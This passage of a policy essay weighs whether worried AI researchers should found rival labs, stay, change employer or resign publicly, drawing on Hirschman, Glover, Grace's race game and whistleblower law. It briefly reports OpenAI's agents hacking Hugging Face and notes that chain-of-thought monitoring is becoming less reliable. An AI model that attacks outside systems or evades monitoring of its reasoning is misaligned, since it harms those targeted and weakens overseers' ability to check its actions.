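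OpenAI probably did the most to speed up the field, and Anthropic probably did the most to spread safety practices among its rivals. Anthropic's founding is therefore easier to defend than OpenAI's, especially since Anthropic joined a race already under way. Anthropic may even have slowed OpenAI for a while by taking many of its best researchers, but it also gave OpenAI a serious competitor, and nobody has worked out which effect was larger.

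The effects on speed and caution are also hard to separate. ChatGPT hurried the labs, but it also made politicians and the public take AI seriously. Without it, the Bletchley summit would probably not have happened in 2023, and that summit was one of the pressures that led to the frameworks. Some of the caution credited to careful labs may therefore have resulted from the haste.

Better records could settle some of these questions. OpenAI's internal messages from November 2022 might show whether the rumour about Anthropic moved the launch by a week or by six months, and early drafts of OpenAI's framework might show how much it took from Anthropic's. But they wouldn't show what safety researchers would have done with a few more years, or whether they could have done it without large models to study.

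## Founding a rival, changing employer or leaving to warn the public

Researchers who distrust their lab can stay and argue, join a lab they think is safer, start a nonprofit that builds no frontier models, take a government job, or resign and tell the public why. All of these cost less than founding a rival, and none adds another lab to the race.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Exit means leaving, as when a customer switches to another shop. Voice means complaining in the hope that the organisation will improve. Managers notice exits but may not learn what caused them. They learn more from complaints, but they can ignore them. Managers also listen more carefully to people who could leave. But when leaving is easy, those who care most about quality tend to go first,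 so the organisation loses its best critics.

Leaving a company usually does some good by rewarding a better competitor. It does less good when people leave an AI lab over safety and found a rival, because labs match each other's products more readily than they match each other's caution.

Hirschman also noticed that people can't escape some problems by leaving. Parents can take a child out of a bad school, but they still have to live among the people it educates. Their choice is therefore between voice from inside the school and voice from outside it. A researcher who quits because a lab might cause a catastrophe is in the same position, since the catastrophe would reach her wherever she worked.

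| Choice | Effect on the old employer | Effect on the race | Effect on public knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay and argue | Keeps a critic and her work | Little, unless the argument succeeds | Little, unless she speaks publicly |
| Join a lab thought safer | Loses a critic to a rival | Moves talent without adding a lab | Whatever reasons she gives |
| Found a rival | Loses staff and gains a competitor | Adds a team | Often little, as founders tend to be discreet |
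| Start a nonprofit without frontier models | Loses a critic but may get useful research | Little | Published research |
| Join a government | Loses a critic and may gain an inspector | Could slow every lab, if the government acts | Some, though much testing is confidential |
| Resign and speak out | Loses a critic and gets bad publicity | Little directly, more if rules follow | Usually the most |

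### Staying to argue

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the whole industry. Two colleagues then expressed similar concerns without leaving. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

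Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes his position as a trap, because people at the labs believe the risk is real but don't think they can stop alone.

This is about as strongly as an employee can speak out without leaving. Hubinger told the public much of what a departing researcher could have, and he can still experiment on Anthropic's strongest models. But he still works for a company that is building what he fears, and his frankness may even help it recruit.

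Other employees have had less success. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI staff objected to the company's Pentagon contracts, Altman told them they might approve of one military operation and not another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that". In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, an allegation she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that colleagues will draw their own conclusions. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*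 (2026).

OpenAI's staff have shown that employees can influence a lab when they back their demands with a threat to leave. In 2023 more than 700 of them threatened to leave over Sam Altman's firing, and he was back within days. In July 2026 almost twice as many lab employees asked for tools to slow AI development down, but labs can ignore a request much more easily than a mass resignation.

### Joining a lab thought safer

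Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within two weeks to lead work on much the same problem. He had complained, as quoted in Lawfare, that his team at OpenAI was "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". Moving to Anthropic was a sensible remedy, because it had large models and said it would put more of its computing power into safety. He also didn't have to raise money and could get back to work almost at once.

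The move didn't add a lab to the race, but it helped one of OpenAI's competitors. Leike's departure also gave OpenAI a reason to treat its remaining safety staff better, which is one way a race to the top could work. But OpenAI lost a critic, as Hirschman would have predicted, and others soon left too. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left that October after more than six years.

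Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but left after four months. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". Someone who changes employer because the new lab is more careful has accepted the better-actor premise, and may therefore end up working for a faster competitor.

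### Leaving to speak freely

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after ten years there. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering how his words affected the company, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. He didn't say he distrusted the lab, so his exit wasn't a safety-motivated departure. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. Politicians and reporters listened to him because of his scientific record, but Google, which was then hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT, didn't noticeably slow down.

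Brundage made a similar case for independence in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wrote that he had tried to be impartial but was sure his job had biased him somewhat, and he knew it affected how others heard him. He argued that debates on AI policy needed more people with no ties to industry.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Fortune quotes his view that people there who focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized". OpenAI asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He refused, although this put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned, which made up most of his family's wealth.

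In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report crimes and other breaches, and most of the dangers they feared weren't illegal. They asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of a company over AI's risks;
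- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts;
- allow open criticism as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

All four signers who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which says a good deal about how safe they felt.

Later resignations show that the value of a public warning depends on what the person reveals. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises" (quoted in Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. A warning about a decision like that would have given the public something to question the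 company about.

Zoë Hitzig was much clearer when she resigned from OpenAI the same week. She had "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT because users had told it about their medical fears and other private matters, which OpenAI could use to manipulate them. Readers could judge the decision to advertise for themselves, although her warning had nothing to do with extinction.

Coxon's warning reached far more people than either. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that by 13 September it had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation. Coxon wrote that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. Giving up those shares made it hard to accuse him of advertising Anthropic's products, though he still owned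 shares in OpenAI.

He revealed no misconduct, and told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He worried about what pressure would do later, and thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify continuing. His central claim wasn't really new either. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question specified loss of control as the cause.

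Nathan Lambert, who writes *Interconnects*, argues that this warning spread because AI's recent mathematical breakthroughs and the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had made the public ready to listen. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*. Lambert thinks Coxon was sincere but that the episode harmed the debate by drawing attention away from cyberattacks and other more probable disasters and towards extinction, which he considers extremely unlikely. Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon left readers frightened without telling them what to do.

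David Robinson answered that more clearly when he left OpenAI in October 2026. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years there, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves its protections afterwards. He said this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted labs to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that a single human mistake can't cause a disaster.

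This is a good criticism of OpenAI's long-standing case for gradual release. It comes from someone who saw that process many times, and it doesn't depend on his colleagues being greedy or stupid. He called them smart people who try to make good choices. But the nuclear comparison has a weakness. Engineers understand fairly well how reactors fail, while nobody has a comparable theory for advanced AI, so extra layers of protection might all fail in the same way.

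OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* that the company shelved the launch of a model that week after it failed the company's safety tests. That counts in OpenAI's favour, but Robinson would presumably say that a good safety culture should find such problems long before a launch.

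### What the warnings changed

Kokotajlo got the quickest result. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees who wouldn't promise never to criticise the company could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't mention the promise. Reporters revealed the terms in May 2024. Within days Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI released most former employees from their promises and let Kokotajlo keep his shares. OpenAI gave up little by changing the terms, which would have been hard to defend in public.

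The law took longer to change. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. This meets part of what the letter's signers asked for. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that after late amendments, only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents are protected from retaliation for reporting such a danger. Coxon trained models, so he might not have qualified. The law protects reports to managers and public authorities but does little for someone who goes straight to the public.

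The European Union has broader protection in some ways. Its general whistleblower directive covers contractors and former employees, and can protect public disclosure when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. But the report must still concern a breach, so a researcher who thinks a legal training run is reckless gets less protection.

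The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. In May 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), that would forbid retaliation against people who report serious dangers from AI. Companies couldn't use employment contracts to remove that protection. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in its favour. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still asking Congress to pass and widen such protection. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

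Other proposals advanced at about the same time. In August two House members, one from each party, introduced a bill that would turn much of California's and New York's approach into federal law, according to *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi. Coxon's post brought three senators with very different views on AI together behind one safety bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). That is impressive for a few social media posts, but a bill needs far more than three senators to become law.

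The warnings have had much less effect on what the labs build. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and four days after the resignation he published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Coxon may have influenced the timing, though Amodei could well have been writing the essay already. Under his plan, Anthropic would still build more powerful models. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

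People who warn the public seem to have the most effect when they ask for something specific that a company or legislature can do with little sacrifice, such as removing a clause from a contract. Giving up the lead in AI would be a much larger sacrifice, and no lab has yet done it in response to a resignation.

### Research outside the labs, and government

Geoffrey Irving has made several of these choices. He worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, then became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies how to control them. In June 2026 he and colleagues from the institute and from Timaeus, a research group, launched the nonprofit Sequent Research, now called Resolution. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the launch in his newsletter and gave the founders' reason in the headline, "alignment is not on track"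 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*).

Irving's disagreement with Amodei goes back to OpenAI. In an interview with the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he recalled that they sketched their positions on blackboards around 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought developers could train a model on plenty of good behaviour, make it larger and expect the good behaviour to carry over. Irving expected a sharp change once models passed the human level, because no training data would come from above that level.

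Irving's favourite example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. The team trained it to answer factual questions without being racist, and it did fairly well. When they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. A more capable model would probably not make that mistake, but Irving doubts that anyone should rely on superintelligence to generalise better in every way that matters.

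Amodei and Irving had the same information in the same lab but made opposite plans. Amodei founded a company that could train the largest models, while Irving founded an organisation that looks for mathematical reasons to expect AI to behave well and says it will do "no large training runs". Like Bengio's LawZero, Irving's organisation rejects the view that worried researchers must build their own frontier model.

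Some of the evidence supports Irving. An important problem with debate between AIs emerged when Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, had pairs of people argue about physics questions. The dishonest debater could win with a complicated false argument, because the honest one could tell that something was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Discovering this problem didn't require a large model, and Irving says the field still has no good solution.

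Resolution gives two reasons for not joining a lab. The first is that its research may show that aligning superintelligence is harder than the labs hope, and people outside the labs can say so more loudly ("We might need to yell"). The second is that urgent work on current models tends to draw researchers inside labs into the same few approaches.

The nonprofit's weakest point is its access to models. It expects labs to keep some of their strongest models private for long periods and to refuse to share them with outsiders who lack expensive security. It also admits that it competes with smaller groups for the field's few experienced researchers.

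Money is less of a problem than it once was, because a worried group with a strong reputation can raise a large sum without promising investors a product. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has granted Resolution up to $160 million, of which $108 million is firm and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. The full amount would be more than Anthropic announced at its launch. Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

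But Coefficient Giving's main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and Resolution expects much of the next wave of AI safety funding to come from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic shareholders. Resolution may find it harder to criticize the companies whose success funds its work.

Another option is to work in government, as Irving has done. A government can make rules for every lab, and the British institute tests models before release. But British law doesn't require the labs to cooperate, and officials can't always publish what they find. Irving now thinks the right time to slow AI development has already passed. He guesses that fewer than ten people could slow it if they all agreed, which would make a job close to them, in a lab or a government, unusually valuable.

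### Rotblat's exit from the Manhattan Project

AI researchers often compare themselves to the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Right to Warn letter, has written that he sometimes imagined himself as one of those physicists, joining the project to stop Hitler and then watching the aftermath of Hiroshima with growing horror.

Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, left it. He later recalled his shock in March 1944, soon after he arrived at Los Alamos, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Russians. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its effort, and he asked to go home. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He agreed not to discuss his reasons with colleagues, who were told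 that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He left on Christmas Eve, and the project tested a bomb seven months later.

Rotblat's exit had no visible effect on the bomb, partly because it was silent. But the scientists who stayed and argued did no better. In July 1945 about 70 of them signed a petition asking President Truman to hold back from using the bomb, and it didn't reach him before Hiroshima. Rotblat achieved much more later, surely helped by his reputation as the man who had walked out. He helped start the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met privately to discuss arms control. The meetings helped prepare the ground for the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, and Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash.

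The comparison is inexact because Rotblat worked under wartime secrecy for a government and could hardly have founded a competing bomb project. But he left once his reason for joining was gone. A researcher who works at an American lab because of China, or at Anthropic because of OpenAI, could decide now what evidence would remove that reason and keep checking for it. Coxon's remark about excessive paranoia suggests that few people do this.

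### Founding and warning compared

| | Founding a rival | Warning the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Needs hundreds of millions of dollars, then billions, but can make founders very rich | Costs a salary and perhaps unvested shares |
| Access to models | Full access to its own, if it can afford to train them | Ends on the last day of work |
| Credibility | Suffers because the founder gains from criticising a competitor | High at first, especially after giving up money, but fades |
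| Legal risk | Disputes over trade secrets and recruiting | Confidentiality agreements, with patchy protection |
| Reversibility | Very low once staff, investors and rivals have responded | The person can't take the warning back, but commits nobody else |
| Effect on competition | Adds a competitor | Adds none, and may lead to rules for every lab |

California courts won't enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, but they will enforce a promise to protect trade secrets. A researcher in San Francisco may therefore face less legal risk by leaving to start a rival lab immediately than by publishing her concerns about her old one.

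Founding a rival and warning the public also interfere with each other. If the Amodeis had publicly explained in 2021 why they didn't trust Altman, many readers would have dismissed it as an attack on a competitor. They were discreet, and OpenAI's directors had to work out much the same concerns for themselves over the next three years. The best argument for founding a rival is that it keeps worried people close to the strongest models, whereas a warning is based on what someone knew when they left. Models are improving so fast that this knowledge may be badly out of date within a year.

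### One researcher's choice

Suppose a senior safety researcher thinks her lab is moving too fast. She has $6 million in shares that vest in a year, and investors have offered her $300 million to found her own lab.

The offer is large, but it is less than a third of SSI's first funding round, so she would soon need far more. Suppose her lab had a 2% chance of reaching AGI first and would run ten percentage points less risk than the world faces without it. By the simple test for entry, the lab would do net harm if it raised its rivals' risk by more than about 0.2 points. She can't predict such a small effect, so she has no good reason to think founding the lab would help.

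She should ask the investors what they would do with the money if she said no. If they would fund a team that cares less about safety, her lab would take that team's place instead of adding another competitor to the race, and the offer would look much better.

The shares matter less than they seem to. Before tax, $6 million would pay ten people $200,000 a year for three years, so waiting for the shares could be a responsible choice if her worry is general. But if she knows that the lab plans to release a model next month without finishing its safety tests, a warning in a year will be too late. She should also distrust her own judgment if she keeps finding the evidence inconclusive while she waits to be paid.

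If she knows something that specific, she should see a lawyer before she resigns, take it to the board, and then to a public authority that can protect her. Going to the press first would probably get more attention, but she would lose most of her legal protection. If she knows only what Hubinger has already said in public, her resignation will add little information, and she can't count on it getting 169 million views.

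Finally, her choice depends on what her research requires. If she has to retrain the strongest models, she should ask her lab for a specific amount of computing power by a specific date, and move to another lab if it refuses. If she can do the work with theory and smaller models, she could join a nonprofit that leaves her free to speak. Either way, she could still found a lab later if she finds that a worse one would otherwise take its place.

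## What repeated foundings imply about the argument

The researcher with a $300 million offer has to ask who would get the money if she refused. Founders have been answering a larger version of that question since 2015, nearly always by saying that somebody else would build advanced AI anyway.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Weapons scientists and arms dealers relied on this defence long before AI labs did. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 essay, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but correctly points out that another candidate would otherwise take the job. People could defend almost anything this way, since somebody will always agree to be a hired killer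 or a torturer.

The defence is hard to refute for anyone who, like Glover, judges actions by their results. *Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2021) explains that, on his view, an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. He therefore looks for differences that people tend to miss.

People often overlook their share of a large harm. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so the next time each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm rather than for none of it. Similarly, if fifty companies each bring AGI forward by a week, nobody will notice any one company's contribution, but together they leave safety researchers with almost a year less to work.

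This doesn't help if a rival would have done exactly the same work. Glover turns to side effects for that case. A scientist who refuses the weapons job can look for more useful research, which the replacement might not have done. Refusing on principle also makes such work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and accepting does the opposite. A scientist who takes the job and campaigns against chemical weapons will look like a hypocrite.

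Glover admits that these effects are sometimes too small to matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job. The founders of AI labs were in nearly the opposite position. Sutskever and the Amodeis could have worked almost anywhere, and their refusal to build advanced AI would have drawn public attention.

But founders, unlike the weapons scientist, also say they would do the work better than their replacements, which would count in their favour if true. The inevitability premise therefore can't justify a lab without the better-actor premise. Politicians use a related argument to defend arms sales to oppressive governments, saying the victims would be no worse off because the buyer would get the weapons anyway. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, the philosopher James Christensen replies that such sales often do leave the victims worse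 off.

### Technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the premise. She thinks "people make real choices about technology" and that economic forces are weaker than they seem. Altman asked in 2015 whether anyone could stop AI. Grace objects that people who reason this way treat a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all.

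Her examples include technologies that would have been worth a lot:

- American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year.
- Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic editing of babies, despite the possible advantages and without an explicit agreement. A scientist who edited babies in China went to prison.
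- Biologists organised a moratorium on some early genetic engineering and then agreed on rules for it.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* also estimates what restraint cost. Geoengineering to cool the planet might bring $1–10 trillion a year in benefits for $1–10 billion, but scientists and activists have prevented most research on it. American safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build.

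Some of this restraint was probably foolish, but if societies can hold back vaccines and cheap energy, they can hold back other valuable things too.

AI Impacts acknowledges that the comparison with AI has limits. No single company could have collected most of the benefits of geoengineering, whereas AI companies expect to collect a good deal of AI's. Inspectors can recognise a half-built reactor more easily than they can tell whether a datacentre is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine. Two reactors are about twice as dangerous as one, so a ban on reactors helps even if some are built, but a single powerful AI might endanger everyone.

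AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. By that reasoning, the best time to delay AGI was around 2010, when hardly anyone was trying to build it.

### The reply from competition

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent bluntly gave the usual reply in September 2026, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" and adding that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The lab employees' July statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, had applied the same point to "each company—and country".

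In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that OpenAI is working towards AI that improves itself because the company believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He doesn't think the field as a whole should greatly speed up research.

Grace tests the competitive argument with a simple game. Two players can each build AI at a cost of one unit. If either builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything, worth ten units. If they survive, a lone builder takes the other player's ten. One player's average results are:

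| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back. With these payoffs, racing is always better if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never better if it is above 90%.

Grace made up the numbers, and in this version extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse, the 45% threshold falls to about 8%. Anthropic's Hubinger, whose own estimate is above 10%, should then want to hold back if his rivals would too.

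The game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger, which critics of new labs dispute. Suppose each builder independently has a 10% chance of causing extinction, so that two builders together have a 19% chance. If extinction is ten times as bad as losing, staying out is then slightly better even when the rival builds.

Competition is therefore a good reason to race only for someone who thinks that the danger is fairly small or that a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction. Bessent's remark fits the second view. Grace adds that if America would slow down if it weren't for China, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

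### How the premise makes itself true

Glover describes spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. When people lose confidence in a currency, fewer buy it, so still more lose confidence. The inevitability premise can work the same way. A founder who expects others to build AGI starts a lab. The lab's progress persuades investors and rivals that AGI is possible, so more of them try, and the next founder has better grounds for the same expectation.

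Geoengineering shows how quickly restraint can end. Scientists treated the subject as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. AI Impacts reports that the number of papers then rose more than twentyfold within two years. AGI was similarly disreputable when Hassabis and Legg started DeepMind, and their success helped make it respectable.

An older forum post, *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down*, argued that no major organisation outside those three labs was following a solid plan to build AGI. That is no longer true, and the post's dismissal of language models as a route to AGI now looks wrong. But if it was roughly right about the competition at the time, the rivals these labs feared would build AGI were mostly each other.

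Employees can also keep the spiral going. Nolan reports that when Coxon resigned, he asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Each person who stays for that reason helps it happen. The money already at stake has the same effect. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on the story investors tell about AI.

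The premise is much truer in 2026 than it was in 2010, but this doesn't vindicate the people who first relied on it, because their own labs did much of the building. Google would probably have built large language models eventually, but the founders influenced when this happened and how many competitors there were.

Closing a lab could also reverse the spiral. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments would take notice if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its product might kill everyone. They surely would, but the company's researchers would have offers from rivals the same day, as OpenAI's staff did from Microsoft in 2023, so the company would need to time its closure for when governments were ready to act.

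### What past drift says about the next lab

The fact that several labs were founded on the same argument is weak evidence about whether it is right, because it would persuade successive groups worried about AI if it were good or if it flattered them. The labs' records are more informative.

If the founder of a new lab is right that an earlier careful lab has drifted from its purpose, then sincere founders with impressive safeguards have failed before, and outsiders should expect it to happen again. There is less need for the new lab if the founder is wrong.

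A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace roughly quantifies this inference. If d out of n earlier labs drifted, the chance that the next one will drift is (d + 1)/(n + 2). The rule starts as if one lab had already drifted and one had held firm, so the chance is 50% before any evidence. If DeepMind under Google and OpenAI both drifted, the chance for the next lab is 75%.

That would badly weaken a founder's case. In the earlier example, a new lab has a 25% chance of winning and would run a 10% risk of disaster if it won, compared with 20% if a rival won. If the lab has a 75% chance of becoming no safer than its rivals, its expected risk if it won rises to 17.5%. Its entry would then do net harm if it raised the rivals' risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points, instead of 3.3.

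But the 75% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. The two cases are linked, because OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind and both labs faced the same steep rise in the cost of computing. Counting them as one case lowers the figure to 67%. Someone who counts both cases but starts out more hopeful, as if they had already seen four labs hold firm and one drift, gets only 43%.

The people who judged that these labs had drifted, such as Musk and Dario Amodei, knew a lot about the labs, but as competitors with old quarrels they also had reasons to think badly of them.

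The most serious problem is that nobody has agreed on what counts as drift. If it means losing the founders' original plan, both labs drifted. If it means becoming less careful than the companies that would otherwise lead, the Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that neither did, since both score well above Meta, and the same rule then gives 25%. A founder starting a lab today would also have to decide whether Anthropic drifted when it dropped its unilateral promise to pause. If all three labs drifted, the figure is 80%.

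### Four explanations of the pattern

The way each lab changed is better evidence than the number of labs that changed. The repeated foundings have at least four possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Facts that fit | Facts that don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The argument is unsound | New labs add danger even when their founders mean well | OpenAI's founding started a bidding war for researchers, and ChatGPT made Google hurry | Most of the labs with a safety rationale get better safety grades than their rivals |
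| The argument is sound, but founders can't bind themselves | Sincere promises loosen when they become expensive | OpenAI played down its promise to stop competing, and Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause | SSI has still sold nothing |
| Each founding was right given the alternatives | Each lab is more careful than the one that would have taken its place | Anthropic has better grades than OpenAI, and OpenAI has better grades than Meta | xAI has worse grades than Meta |
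| Safety language mainly attracts talent and money | Labs stress the danger when recruiting and act on it only when that is cheap | Musk and Brockman both wrote privately about its value to OpenAI | Founders expressed the same fears in private, and some gave up money or power over them |

There is good evidence that safety attracts people. Calcalist reports that Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits the same reputation with helping Anthropic keep its staff.

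But marketing alone is a poor explanation. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?* points out that the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly played down the risk of extinction. If frightening people were simply good for business, more of these executives would do it. The post also finds that Altman began to play down the risk as OpenAI came under pressure from investors and regulators, which suggests that warning of extinction can hurt business.

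Safety language could still explain much of the pattern even if every founder is sincere. Many researchers want to work for people who share their fears, so founders who are afraid recruit better, and their labs are more likely to reach the frontier. Frontier labs would then tend to have worried founders even if that worry did nothing to make AI safer.

The idea that founders can't bind themselves fits the most facts. It explains why people who seem sincere keep loosening their promises, and why two attorneys general achieved more at OpenAI than its own directors. But it isn't really a defence of the founding argument, because if founders in general can't keep their promise to stay careful, premise 6 is false. "Sound but unbindable" can mean only that the founders were right about the world but overestimated their ability to keep that promise.

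Different explanations may also fit different labs. The third explanation fits Anthropic, which joined a race already under way, better than it fits OpenAI, whose founders added a second serious competitor to the field.

### The best defence of the labs

Defenders can point out that if these labs vanished, the companies left at the frontier would be Meta, Mistral and several Chinese labs. The Future of Life Institute gives each of them an F for its plans to control AI as capable as people. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote in September that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, and the grades suggest that this fear is reasonable.

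The worried labs have also produced methods that others can use. Pachocki argues that progress on safety has usually been closely linked to progress in AI generally. He cites training on human feedback and chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Researchers could develop this monitoring only after someone had built models that reason in writing. This is a better argument for working at the frontier than the one in OpenAI's Charter.

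The defence works best for labs that already exist. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, it would leave the race to OpenAI, Google and the rest, and the world might well be worse off. But labs founded out of concern about AI did a great deal to create the current frontier, so this comparison is little help in deciding whether they should have started in 2010 or 2015, or whether anyone should start another now that several exist. The defence also depends on the labs' safety methods continuing to work, and Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" as models improve.

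### The best criticism

In *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, Remmelt Ellen wants people to judge Anthropic by its original justification, asking whether its researchers put safety first and whether they set an example that led to a race to the top. Ellen answers no to both. The test is fair, but a defender can reply that a disappointing lab may still be better than the alternative.

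This reply can't answer the criticism made by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they argue in the book that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI, with consequences that could end humanity. If they are right, who builds AI doesn't change the outcome, so premise 3 is false and a worried founder gains nothing by building it first.

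They also reject the premise that advanced AI is inevitable. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's website, they note that every American state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. They think much regulation is excessive, but find it absurd that societies would restrain housing and medicine and not a technology that could kill everyone. They propose a narrow ban on developing more advanced AI. People could keep today's chatbots, and regulators could allow medical AI with enough oversight. In their experience, people who say the race can't be stopped haven't understood that winning it would be fatal.

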